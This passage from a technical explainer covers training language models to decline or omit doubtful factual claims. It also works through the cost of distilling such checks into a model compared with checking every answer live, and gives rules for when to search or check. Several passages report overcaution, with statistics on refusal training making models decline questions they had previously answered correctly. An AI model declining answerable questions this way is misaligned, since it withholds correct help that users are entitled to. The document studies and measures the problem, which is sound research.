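The same example shows a weakness in the method. The question is who was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. The model's first answer is Eisenhower and its second is Truman, which is correct. Because the answers differ, the example teaches the model to decline a question it has just answered correctly.

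The training text also contains wrong answers, which the student could learn as facts. To prevent this, the researchers tried excluding from the loss either only the wrong parts or everything up to the last wrong part. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on unseen trivia questions.

| Qwen2.5-3B | Right | Wrong | Declined, though right before training | Other refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
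| Original | 55.5% | 40.5% | – | 4.0% |
| Trained to decline what it had got wrong | 33.5% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 38.5% |
| Agreement among samples, checked at answer time | 14.8% | 1.7% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| VeriFY, nothing left out | 46.6% | 11.0% | 10.4% | 32.0% |
| VeriFY, wrong parts left out | 50.0% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 28.0% |
| VeriFY, everything up to the last wrong part left out | 52.2% | 19.1% | 5.8% | 22.9% |

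Simple refusal training made the model decline 40% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. VeriFY, with the wrong parts left out, reduced this to 15%. Compared with simple refusal training, it gave 16.5 points more right answers and 8 points more wrong ones. VeriFY is therefore better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about twice the reward for a right one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 67%. Above that threshold, simple refusal training is better, even though it causes more needless refusals.

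The sampling check did badly here partly because the small Qwen model often misjudged whether its own samples agreed. The check worked much better with Gemma-2-9B, with 74.0% of answers right and 11.3% wrong. VeriFY did slightly better in one generation, with 74.3% right and 9.7% wrong.

The training also helped on other questions, but less. On HotpotQA, VeriFY cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 46.7% to 23.7% of questions, while right answers fell from 37.0% to 30.2%. Of the answers the model still gave, 44% were wrong. Simple refusal training cut wrong answers to 8.5%, but made the model decline more than half of the questions it had answered correctly before.

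Training examples written by one model may not teach another to decline. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on examples written by Gemma-2-2B, it declined no more often than before. Examples from a larger model in the same family also taught fairly little caution, perhaps because the larger model answers many questions that the smaller one should decline.

### Leaving out single claims

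Refusing to write a whole biography is a poor approach when the model is reliable on 15 of the claims and unreliable on five. *Only Say What You Know* reports that training Qwen3-8B to decline cut its average VeriScore on five sets of long-answer questions from 65.6 to 30.2. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, which gives zero to any answer with no supported claims, so a justified refusal scores the same as a completely invented biography.

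The paper's own method teaches the model to leave out doubtful material. The model first answers 5,000 questions, writing out its reasoning. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and a program labels the step reliable if a large enough share of them is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or softening anything that rests on unreliable steps and adding nothing new. The model trains on the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer. After training, it labels its own steps as it reasons, without searching, and uses the labels to decide what to include in its answer.

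The threshold follows the same logic as the rewards for declining. If a true claim earns *u* points, a false one loses *v* and an omitted one earns nothing, the model should include a claim when its chance of being true is at least *v*/(*u* + *v*). The paper also shows that small errors in estimating this chance have little effect on the expected score. If the estimate is off by at most ε, the model makes the wrong choice only for claims within ε of the threshold, and each mistake lowers the expected score by at most (*u* + *v*)ε. With *u* = *v* = 1, an estimate that is off by 10 percentage points lowers the expected score by at most 0.2 points per claim.

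In the experiments, thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. If the threshold is treated as a probability, 0.4 implies that the penalty for a false claim is only two-thirds of the reward for a true one. That ratio suits a score that rewards detail but would be too lenient for medical advice.

| Qwen3-8B, average of five question sets | Claims supported | Recall | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 |
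| Trained to decline | 32.5% | 32.1% | 30.2 |
| Trained to label steps and omit unreliable claims | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1 |
| The same, then distilled from a larger model | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6 |

In the last row, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already learned the method. It supplied next-token probabilities for text the student generated. The teacher received no extra evidence, so this setup avoids the main cause of overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues describe, but the teacher may still encode facts that the smaller student doesn't.

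The students' final answers were 63% shorter, but recall fell by only a few points. VeriScore caps recall, so a very detailed answer can lose many true claims without scoring lower. The real loss of detail is probably larger than the drop in recall shown in the table.

The labels influence what the student writes. Changing some labels from unreliable to reliable made the final answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. But the labels do not catch every unsupported claim. The share of supported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies rose from 30.7% to 45.6% before the final distillation stage, so more than half still lacked support. The training data may be partly responsible, because GPT-5's rewriting raised the average share of supported claims only from 68% to 80% in a sample of 1,000 answers.

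## Comparing the cost of training once with checking every answer

A student that has learned to leave out doubtful claims still makes some mistakes that a live check would catch. Whether a developer should accept those mistakes depends partly on how much money the training saves, which depends on how many answers the student gives before it needs retraining.

| | Training once | Checking every answer |
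|---|---|---|
| Before the first answer | Writing practice answers, checking them, training, evaluation | Setting up the checker and any index it searches |
| With each answer | Any reasoning the student writes first, any surcharge for running a custom model | The checker's tokens, search fees, delay |
| Over time | The whole first row again when facts or the base model change | Keeping the index and the checker up to date |

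### Break-even volume

The break-even volume is the number of answers after which training once has cost less than checking each answer. If training costs *F* in total, a live-checked answer costs *c* and an answer from the student costs *d*, then:

break-even volume = *F*/(*c* − *d*)

Suppose a developer samples eight practice answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Each answer contains 20 claims, and checking a claim costs $0.001. Checking all the practice answers then costs 20,000 × 8 × 20 × $0.001 = $3,200. Training, evaluation and the small cost of generating the practice answers add $1,800, bringing the total to $5,000. If the student costs as much to run as the base model, it saves the cost of checking each answer, 20 × $0.001 = $0.02. The developer therefore breaks even after $5,000/$0.02 = 250,000 answers. That would take more than eight months at 1,000 answers a day, or two and a half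 days at 100,000 a day.

The price of a check appears on both sides of this sum. If the developer checks *m* practice answers at a price of *k* each and spends *R* on everything else, the break-even volume is (*mk* + *R*)/*k*, or:

*m* + *R*/*k*

In the example, the break-even volume is 160,000 + 90,000 = 250,000 answers. However expensive the checks are, the developer can't break even until the student has given as many answers as the developer checked in training. Making checks ten times as expensive lowers the break-even volume only to 169,000, while sampling four answers per prompt instead of eight lowers it to 170,000. The original FactTune experiment used only 2,960 checked biographies, so this kind of training can break even much sooner if a small set of practice answers is enough.

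With reward training, *m* is harder to predict because the checker keeps scoring new answers until training ends. A run of 500 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt needs 256,000 checks. OpenAI charges for training time and for the tokens used by any models that grade the answers, according to its *Billing guide for the reinforcement fine tuning API*. Training time grows when difficult problems make the model reason for longer.

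### The same sum at late-2026 prices

The assumed $0.001 per claim is too low for a developer who pays for web searches and too high for one with its own index. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that OpenAI launched the small model GPT-6 Luna in September at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If Luna splits a 500-token answer into 20 claims, then reads 2,000 tokens of evidence and writes 50 tokens for each claim, the check costs $0.0048 per answer, or $0.00024 per claim. OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search per claim adds $0.01 per claim, or $0.20 per answer.

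The student in this example is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists it at $0.30 per million tokens for reading prompts, $0.807 for writing and $1.463 for training. Writing 160,000 practice answers costs about $70. Preference training on one pair of answers per prompt costs about $140, which covers three passes through the data and one more to compute the frozen copy's probabilities. Having people check 300 answers for the final evaluation adds $1,200. Everything except the automatic checks therefore costs about $1,410.

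| Where the checker looks | Checking one answer | Training once | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web | $0.2048 | $34,178 | 167,000 |
| The developer's files, with OpenAI's search tool ($2.50 per 1,000 calls) | $0.0548 | $10,178 | 186,000 |
| The developer's own index, with no search fee | $0.0048 | $2,178 | 454,000 |

The price of a check varies by a factor of more than 40, but the break-even volume varies by a factor of less than three. These calculations leave out salaries and the cost of running an index. Adding $3,000 for a week of an engineer's time raises the first break-even volume only to 182,000 answers, but raises the last to nearly 1.1 million. When checks are cheap, the labor can easily cost more than the computing.

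The developer can reduce the cost of the practice checks by waiting for the results, which a live system can't do. OpenAI takes 40% off Luna's token prices for eligible background requests with an eight-hour deadline. A developer using its own index would then break even after about 390,000 answers instead of 454,000. The discount doesn't apply to search fees, so it barely reduces the cost of web checks.

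A price cut after training raises the break-even volume, because the developer has already paid for training and each avoided check now saves less money. If Luna's prices halved after a developer with its own index had spent $2,178 on training, the break-even volume would double to about 907,000 answers.

Sometimes the student costs so much to run that it saves nothing. OpenAI charges $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, so a 500-token answer to a 100-token prompt costs $0.0063. Luna can write an answer of the same length, split it into claims and judge them all against the developer's own index for about $0.0051. Luna's checked answers might be better or worse, but the older student would cost more at any volume. A developer should therefore compare the student with the best live system available now, including one built on a newer model.

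### Repeating the training

If the developer repeats the entire process every month to keep the student's facts current, the break-even volumes in the table apply to each month. With web checks, the student would have to give 167,000 answers a month to break even.

Much of the work may not need repeating. If only a quarter of the practice prompts concern facts that can change, the developer can recheck 40,000 answers each month, retrain on the full set and evaluate the new student. The first month still costs $34,178 with web checks, but later months cost $9,602 each. The average over a year is $11,650 a month, which the developer recovers if the student gives about 57,000 answers a month.

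With the developer's own index, the same schedule costs an average of $1,650 a month but needs 344,000 answers a month to break even. Evaluation makes up most of that cost, and the developer can't safely skip it because O'Neill and colleagues found that learning new facts can make earlier ones unusable. When live checks are cheap and the facts change often, distillation therefore pays for itself only if the service answers a very large number of questions.

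Developers also have to retrain when new base models replace old ones. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same date as their base models, and it gave three months' notice that it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. A developer who trained a GPT-4.1 student when the model came out in April 2025 will have had 21 months to recover the cost, while one who trained a student in October 2026 will have had three months.

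That developer can't simply train a replacement through the same service. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027. A developer who has downloaded an open model's weights can keep running them, but training services drop open models too. On June 12, 2026, Thinking Machines retired more than a dozen models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the student in several of the factuality experiments.

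A developer who changes models may be able to reuse the prompts and some of the source passages. The verdicts on the old model's answers are less useful, because preference training works best with answers written by the model being trained.

### When the student makes more errors

The break-even formula treats an answer from the student as equal to a checked one. If the student's answers contain *e* more wrong claims on average, and each wrong claim costs somebody *w*, the true saving per answer is:

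saving = *c* − *d* − *ew*

The table uses the first example, with a training cost of $5,000 and a live check that costs $0.02.

| Extra wrong claims per answer | Cost of a wrong claim | Saving per answer | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | $0.020 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | $0.05 | $0.015 | 333,000 |
| 0.1 | $0.15 | $0.005 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | $0.01 | $0.010 | 500,000 |
| 1 | $0.02 | $0 | None |
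| 1 | $0.05 | −$0.030 | None |

If the student leaves one more wrong claim in each answer and a wrong claim costs more than $0.02, distillation loses money at any volume, and each additional answer adds to the loss. In the last row, a million answers would save $20,000 in checks but cause $50,000 in damage, on top of the $5,000 spent on training.

If an employee who earns $20 an hour takes one minute to correct a wrong claim, the mistake costs $0.33. At that rate, using the student instead of paying two cents to check each answer saves money only if the student makes fewer than about one extra wrong claim in every 17 answers. Compared with web checks at $0.2048 per answer, the limit is about ten in every 17. A wrong claim in a film recommendation might cost almost nothing, while one about a drug dose could cost far more than any check.

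A live check also deletes some true claims, which have value. Suppose a live check had passed 90% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones in the original Llama-1 model's biographies from the Yo-Yo Ma experiment. The checked biographies would have averaged 12.4 true claims and 1.8 false ones. The trained student averaged 14.8 and 3.8, or about 2.4 more true claims and 2 more false ones. If a true claim does as much good as a false one does harm, the student is slightly better even before counting the money it saves. If a false claim does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the student is clearly worse unless checks are very expensive.

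The student also saves users from waiting for a check. Even the fast, parallel version of VeriScore took nearly five seconds per answer. For a user whose time is worth $20 an hour, that wait costs about $0.028, which is more than the assumed $0.02 for the check itself. Adding it to the saving per answer in the first example would lower the break-even volume from 250,000 answers to about 105,000. The delay matters less if the user can read the draft while the check runs, and not at all for a report that isn't needed until the next morning.

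### What answering from documents costs

Many live systems search for evidence before they answer instead of checking claims afterward. A distilled student could replace either kind, so the cost of searching also affects the comparison. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this cost in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, using documents from a fictional company, including emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. They asked the same 500 questions as the collection grew from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. The same Qwen3.6-27B model wrote the answers in every system.

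The simplest system ran one BM25 search, put the five best passages in the prompt and answered, using about 5,800 tokens per question. At the other extreme, an agent listed folders, searched for words and opened files, making up to 80 model calls per question. It used 226,000 tokens with the smallest collection and 343,000 with 21,614 documents, or 39 and 60 times as many as BM25. The agent was slightly more accurate than BM25 with the smallest collection, but became less accurate than BM25 as the collection grew.

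Wang and colleagues then gave the agent a BM25 search tool and compared all three systems on 150 of the questions, using the full collection. The score combines correctness and completeness, with a maximum of 100. The last two columns apply OpenAI's input prices to every token.

| System | Score | Tokens per question | At GPT-6 Luna's price | At GPT-6.2 Sol's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search | 54.8 | 5,800 | $0.0006 | $0.012 |
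| Agent with BM25 search | 69.4 | 101,000 | $0.010 | $0.20 |
| Agent searching files | 36.9 | 895,000 | $0.090 | $1.79 |

The prices are rough, because output tokens cost more than input tokens and text that an agent rereads can cost much less. Even so, comparing against a poorly chosen system can easily make distillation look better than it should. If training cost $5,000 and the live system used Luna, a student would break even after 56,000 answers against the agent that searches files, and after about 495,000 against the much more accurate agent with BM25. Against a single BM25 search, it would break even after 8.6 million answers.

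Teaching a student what these documents contain would probably cost much more than $5,000. The Active Reading experiment used a trillion tokens of generated text to cover Wikipedia's 6 million articles, or about 167,000 per article. If each company document needed as much, the full collection would require 85 billion tokens. At Thinking Machines' prices for Qwen3.5-9B, generating that text would cost about $69,000, and a single training pass on it would cost $125,000. The student would break even with the BM25 agent after about 19 million answers, assuming it was equally accurate, which nobody has tested. Training a model to choose better among facts it has partly learned avoids this expense, since the practice answers don't have to cover every document.

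Live systems also have setup costs, which the developer should subtract from the cost of training. BM25 needs no language model to build its index, but some other systems use one to extract the people, events and relationships from every document and link them in a graph. Wang and colleagues estimate that indexing the full collection this way would take 2.9 billion tokens with HippoRAG 2 and about 102 billion with LightRAG. Even at Luna's input price, the LightRAG index would cost more than $10,000. Neither system was as accurate as BM25 at any collection size where both ran, so a developer shouldn't count an expensive index as a necessary part of live checking.

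Combining retrieval with voting can also take less computation than it seems. *Efficient Test-Time Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the model starts several answers, each based on different documents, stops each draft after a few tokens, and finishes only the one that agrees best with the others. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy from 43.4% with ordinary retrieval to 59.0%. The smallest setting recommended for trivia uses three drafts of five tokens each, so it adds at most 15 generated tokens. However, the paper's measure of computation leaves out the documents that the model has to read for every draft.

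### Preparing documents once and reusing them

Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured in *Librarian Agents* how the cost per question falls as people reuse work done in advance. They trained a model to read a set of documents and organize their contents into summary files before it had seen any questions. A second model then answered questions by reading those files. This is only an analogy for distillation, because the prepared material stays in files outside the weights and the second model has to read some of it for every question.

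If building the files takes *B* tokens and answering a question takes *A*, the number of tokens per question after *q* questions is:

*T*(*q*) = *B*/*q* + *A*

The trained builder used about 179,000 tokens per set of documents, and each answer used about 9,300. Answering a single question therefore takes about 188,000 tokens. The average per question falls to about 27,000 after ten questions, 18,000 after 20 and 11,000 after 100, but it can never fall below 9,300. A distilled student also has a minimum token use per answer, but it is lower because the student doesn't read any files.

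An untrained builder used about 128,000 tokens and wrote far fewer files than the trained builder, so each answer took only about 1,200 tokens. However, 24% of its answers were correct, compared with 64% for the trained builder. At ten questions per set of documents, the trained builder used 34% fewer tokens per correct answer. Singh and colleagues found that the two builders used the same number of tokens per correct answer at 31 questions per set, with a 95% interval of 18 to 54.

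Beyond 31 questions, the untrained builder uses fewer tokens per correct answer because reading the trained builder's files takes more tokens each time. This reverses the usual pattern, in which more use favors the larger investment. But tokens per correct answer accounts only for the tokens used on wrong answers, not for any harm those answers cause the user. Out of 100 questions, the untrained builder's files would lead to about 76 wrong answers and the trained builder's to 36. If wrong answers do harm the user, the trained builder can remain the better choice well beyond 31 questions.

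The token counts don't include training the builder. They also apply only while the documents stay the same, and Singh and colleagues describe keeping the files current as an open problem. However, a developer can delete an outdated file without retraining anything, which is an advantage over storing the information in weights.

### Dropping the check may not shorten the output

A student that runs without a check can still use more tokens than the system it replaces. This happened with the 7B student that Ibrahim and colleagues trained when it was tested on ALFWorld, the simulated household. The table gives the average number of tokens per task on ALFWorld and on WebShop, the simulated store. The 7B results use the ReAct prompt format, and the 14B results average both formats.

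| Model and task | Base | With hints | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, household | 48,700 | 62,700 | 67,600 |
| 7B, shopping | 9,400 | 22,000 | 6,000 |
| 14B, household | 50,100 | 54,000 | 44,800 |
| 14B, shopping | 8,000 | 11,100 | 4,300 |

The 7B student used 8% more tokens than the version with hints on household tasks, but 73% fewer on shopping tasks. The hints averaged only 100 tokens, so removing them could not save much. The number of steps mattered more, and the student averaged 27.9 steps on household tasks, compared with 27.2 for the version with hints, and 7.2 on shopping tasks, compared with 10.1.

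Dividing the tokens used per attempt by the success rate gives the tokens used per completed task. On household tasks, the 7B base model used the fewest tokens per attempt but by far the most per completed task, at about 435,000, compared with 86,000 with hints and 98,000 after distillation. On shopping tasks, the distilled model used about 19,000 tokens per completed task, compared with 245,000 for the version with hints, which completed only 9% of tasks.

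Students that answer factual questions can add the same kind of cost if they reason or write out a check first. At Thinking Machines' price for Qwen3.5-9B, 1,000 tokens of reasoning add about $0.0008 to each answer. That is negligible compared with a $0.20 web check, but it cuts the saving by a sixth when the live check costs $0.0048. A developer should therefore measure how many tokens the student actually generates before calculating the break-even volume.

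### Who pays and who saves

The company that trains a student doesn't always keep the savings. If users pay a fixed monthly fee, the developer pays for both the training and the live checks, so it keeps whatever the student saves. If users pay by usage, they may be paying for the checks themselves. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT rate card*, for example, enterprise customers on token-based pricing pay for input and output tokens. A developer with this kind of pricing pays for the training and may lose revenue when it removes a check, while its customers save money. It has little reason to replace the check unless it can charge more for the distilled model or win customers with lower bills.

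Users usually bear most of the cost of wrong claims under either arrangement. Suppose the developer in the first example charges a fixed fee, and its student leaves one more wrong claim per answer, which costs the user $0.05. Over a million answers, the developer saves $20,000 on checks and pays $5,000 for training, so it gains $15,000 while its users lose $50,000. Distillation would look profitable in the developer's accounts, even though it left the developer and its users $35,000 worse off overall. Refunds, lost customers or legal liability could shift some of the users' loss to the developer, but probably not all of it.

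Large developers can also spread the training cost across customers who could not justify it alone. A law firm that asks 10,000 questions a year would need 25 years to reach a break-even volume of 250,000. A company that serves 100 such firms would reach it in three months if one student worked for all of them. If each firm needs a student trained on its own documents, the training cost recurs for each firm.

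## Deciding which answers still need a check

In the break-even calculations, a developer checks either every answer or none. A service can often do better by checking only some of the student's answers.

### What the weights can't supply

A student model trained in October has no data on who won an election in November. Retraining adds the result, but the student is out of date again after the next change. The student's confidence doesn't help much in identifying outdated answers. If it learned the name of an orchestra's conductor thoroughly, its confidence will stay high after the orchestra hires somebody else.

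Rare facts are a different problem, because a developer could teach them but would have to know in advance which ones users will ask about. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure artworks from local galleries, research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and artworks and papers they had made up. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items appear in the training text just enough to prompt a guess. A system that runs a check only when a name looks unfamiliar could therefore miss the questions that most need one.

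A company can train a student on its private files, but the weights have no access controls. If the student learns everyone's salary, any employee who can use it may be able to extract them. A search tool, by contrast, can check an employee's permissions before it opens a file.

The student's weights also don't record which page a statement came from. A reader who has the source can see who wrote it and when, and whether it supports the claim. A student can write a citation from memory, but that citation may also be false. Searching for a source after the student has answered is more useful because it can show that the claim has support, though not where the student learned it.

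### What live search fixes

HalluHard's main test measures how much live search helps with questions like these. Its 950 opening questions include 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model being tested must cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming. To save money, Fan and colleagues scored only 100 conversations in each of the other three subjects, sampling up to five claims per answer. They scored all 200 programming conversations.

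A claim passes only if the cited source exists as described and its text supports the claim. The judge, a smaller GPT-5 model, searches the web and reads full documents, including PDFs. Confirming that a source exists would not catch every error. One model cited the real SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions are meant to have answers that don't change over time.

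With search, the average hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. These were leading models at the start of 2026, and newer ones may well do better. The rates overstate how many claims were false, because a true claim with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report wrong references separately. Subtracting those from all hallucinated claims leaves the claims that cited a real source but misreported it.

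| Research questions | Wrong reference | Real source, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both models. It halved the share of misreported sources for Claude but barely changed it for GPT-5.2, perhaps partly because GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias. Many of those papers are PDFs that the models could not open from search results. A link is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true. A developer can make it stronger by showing the exact passage beside the claim, so the reader doesn't have to search a 30-page paper for it.

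Depending on the model, 3–20% of the wrong references in the first answer appeared again later in the conversation. Catching an error in the first turn can therefore prevent several, so early checks are more useful than late ones.

### Did search make some answers worse?

Search sometimes raised the hallucination rate. On programming, Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search, while GPT-5.2's fell from 32.2% to 15.8%. On legal cases, Claude's rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

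For programming, the judge marks a whole reply as a hallucination if it contains a single package, import or function call that doesn't exist, so these figures, unlike the others, have nothing to do with citations. Claude's increase of about 20 faulty replies out of 600 could easily be due to chance, and so could GPT-5.2's two-point rise on legal cases, which is based on at most 1,500 claims per version.

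The judge adds some error. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with people 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. These results show that a developer can't assume search helps with every subject, though they don't show that it makes a model worse at programming or law. They also show that Claude improved more where citations matter than it did on average. On the three citing subjects alone, its rate fell from 71.5% to 30.6%.

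### A rule for when to check

In a mixed system, the distilled student writes an answer and an estimate of its confidence. A program then decides whether to send the answer to a checker. It may do so because the student's confidence is low, the topic is recent, or a mistake could do serious harm. If the checker finds an error, the system corrects the answer or declines to answer.

Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *q* the share of wrong answers that the check catches, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, and *k* the price of the check. The check is worth running when:

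*p* × *q* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a student model gives 10,000 one-fact answers. A check costs one cent, about the price of one web search, and catches 80% of errors. Each error costs the user five cents. The rule is then to check an answer when its chance of error exceeds 0.01/(0.8 × 0.05) = 25%.

| Student's accuracy | Answers | Price of checking them | Errors caught | Loss avoided | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
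| 95% | 6,000 | $60 | 240 | $12 | −$48 |
| 80% | 3,000 | $30 | 480 | $24 | −$6 |
| 40% | 1,000 | $10 | 480 | $24 | $14 |

Checking only the last group costs $10 and leaves 1,020 errors, for a total cost of $61, compared with $75 for checking nothing and $115 for checking everything. Which groups need checking depends heavily on the cost of an error. If an error costs 33 cents, the price of a minute of an employee's time in the earlier example, the threshold drops to 3.8% and all three groups need checking. If an error costs two cents, no group needs checking.

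A high chance of error doesn't always justify a check. When no reliable page mentions an obscure violinist, the student is likely to be wrong (*p* is high), but a search is likely to find nothing (*q* is close to zero). Declining to answer uses fewer resources than searching and doesn't mislead anyone.

### How overconfidence breaks the rule

The rule depends on the real chance of error, but the program has only the student's estimate. Suppose the student's confidence is 99% for the first group, 98% for the second and 97% for the third. Every estimated chance of error is then below 3.8%, the threshold for checking when an error costs 33 cents, so the program runs no checks. Checking all 10,000 answers would have cost the developer $100 and saved its users $396.

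This student's confidence estimates are much too high, but they are still in the right order. A developer can correct them by marking a few hundred answers right or wrong by hand. If answers given 97% confidence turn out to be right 40% of the time, the program can use 40% instead.

In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) confirmed that only the order of the confidence scores matters when a developer picks the threshold by testing it on marked questions. When they converted the raw scores into much more accurate probabilities, the decisions stayed the same in all 50 cases they examined. The exact probabilities do matter for a rule like the one above, which compares them with fixed costs.

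No adjustment helps if the student gives every answer 99% confidence. The program then has only the average error rate of 15% to work with, so at five cents per error it checks nothing and misses the $14 saving on the third group. The Qwen3-8B student came close to this after self-distillation, when it gave nearly every tool-use answer maximum confidence. Whether a mixed system can work therefore depends partly on how the developer trains the student's confidence.

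### Choosing whether to search, question by question

Most research on this choice concerns whether to search before giving the final answer, rather than whether to check a finished one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists several signals that can trigger a search, including how well known the subject is, how complex the question looks, and the model's internal activity. It also notes that retrieval can add uncertainty when the passages are irrelevant or conflict.

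Zhe Dong and colleagues measured both effects. They gave Qwen3 models zero, one or five passages, choosing the number based on the model's confidence in an answer from memory. The passages came either from a small pool for each question, which usually contained the answer, or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, where the right one is much harder to find. The last column compares choosing by confidence with the best policy that did not depend on the question, with both limited to an average of two passages per question.

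| Model, questions and source | Right from memory | Right with five passages | Answers fixed by retrieval | Answers spoiled by retrieval | Gain from choosing by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, TriviaQA, pools | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% | 1.1 points |
| 8B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 5.1 points |
| 32B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 1.0 points |
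| 8B, Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% | 0.6 points |

A perfect chooser gets a question right whenever either method does, so its lead over the better of always searching and never searching equals the smaller of the "fixed" and "spoiled" columns. With the pools, that lead is only 3.7 points, because always searching is already nearly perfect. On Wikipedia, a perfect chooser would have gained 13.2 points with the 8B model on TriviaQA. Choosing by confidence gained 5.1 points while skipping the search for 61% of questions.

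Adding the Wikipedia passages turned about a quarter of this model's correct answers into wrong ones. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) calls this effect parametric memory suppression. In an example from *PAIRS* (2025), the search found film director Ava DuVernay's birth year but not enough about Am Rong, the other person in the question, and the model then answered incorrectly.

The rule for checking therefore needs another term when a check can spoil right answers. If it spoils a share *h* of them, it is worth running when:

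*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *h* × *L* + *k*

On TriviaQA, Wikipedia passages corrected 32% of the 8B model's wrong answers and made 24% of its right answers wrong. If those rates held at every level of confidence, a search would be worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeded about 43%, even if it used no resources. With the pools, the threshold would be about 8%. Improving the search program can therefore change which questions need a search more than reducing the resources each search uses.

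A developer who can't search for every question can use the model's confidence to choose which ones to search for. On the TriviaQA pools, accuracy was 77.7% when the model got one passage for every question. Giving a passage to only a random half of the questions would lower accuracy to about 66%, while giving one to the half with the least confident answers kept it at about 73%.

But this reduced the number of passages used without saving time. The model had to write an answer from memory before the program could decide whether to search. That draft took 107 milliseconds, while searching and answering with one passage took 146. Drafting every answer and searching for half of them would take about 180 milliseconds on average, longer than searching every time. On Wikipedia, where reading five passages took 201 milliseconds, the system had to skip more than 53% of searches to save time, and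 it skipped enough to do so. At equal speed, it gained 4.4 points. A developer can avoid the wasted draft by sending questions about last week's news directly to search.

Some gains depend on how the researchers scored the answers. For the 32B model on Natural Questions with Wikipedia, choosing by confidence gained 3.5 points when an answer only had to contain the right name or phrase, but 0.6 points when the answer had to match it exactly.

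A program that chooses how much work to do for each question should also be compared with a simple fixed policy. *Cost-Aware Query Routing in RAG* (Mishra, 2026) reports that a program that chose how much to retrieve used 26% fewer tokens than always retrieving ten passages. But always retrieving three passages used even fewer tokens (197 per question, against the program's 252) and scored slightly higher. The test used only 28 questions and a 15-sentence collection, so it is too small to settle much.

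Accuracy also falls gradually as a model's uncertainty rises, so no threshold cleanly separates safe answers from unsafe ones. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), when the model was allowed to answer from memory at higher levels of uncertainty, more questions skipped the search, but accuracy on those questions fell steadily. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that on mathematics problems a model was most accurate when it chose not to search. The model may simply have skipped searching on easier problems, but its choice is still useful for deciding where to spend money on checks.

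Questions that combine several facts may need a search partway through. The method in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) estimates uncertainty at each reasoning step and searches only where it finds a gap. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, it scored 71.2 for word overlap with the reference answers while averaging 1.8 searches per question. Its lead over an earlier method that alternates searching and reasoning grew from 3.2 points on two-step questions to 8.4 on four-step questions.

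None of these results come from a student distilled from truthfulness checks. Such a student should get more answers right from memory, so search would have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to make wrong. The 32B model in the table gives a rough idea of what to expect, since it did best by skipping search on 86% of TriviaQA questions. Before choosing a policy, a developer should run the student with and without search on a few hundred questions, mark the answers, and count how many search fixes and how many it makes wrong.

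| Type of question | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Well-known fact that doesn't change, cheap mistake | Let the student answer alone |
| Stable fact, low confidence | Apply the rule, and decline if a check is unlikely to find the answer |
| Recent event or changing fact | Search first, whatever the student's confidence |
| Obscure person, paper or product | Search even if the student sounds sure, and decline if nothing reliable turns up |
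| Private records | Search with the user's permissions and show the record |
| Several facts combined | Search at the uncertain step |
| Medical dose, legal filing or other costly mistake | Check every time, show the passage and have a person review it |
| Answer that the reader has to cite | Search and attach the exact passage |
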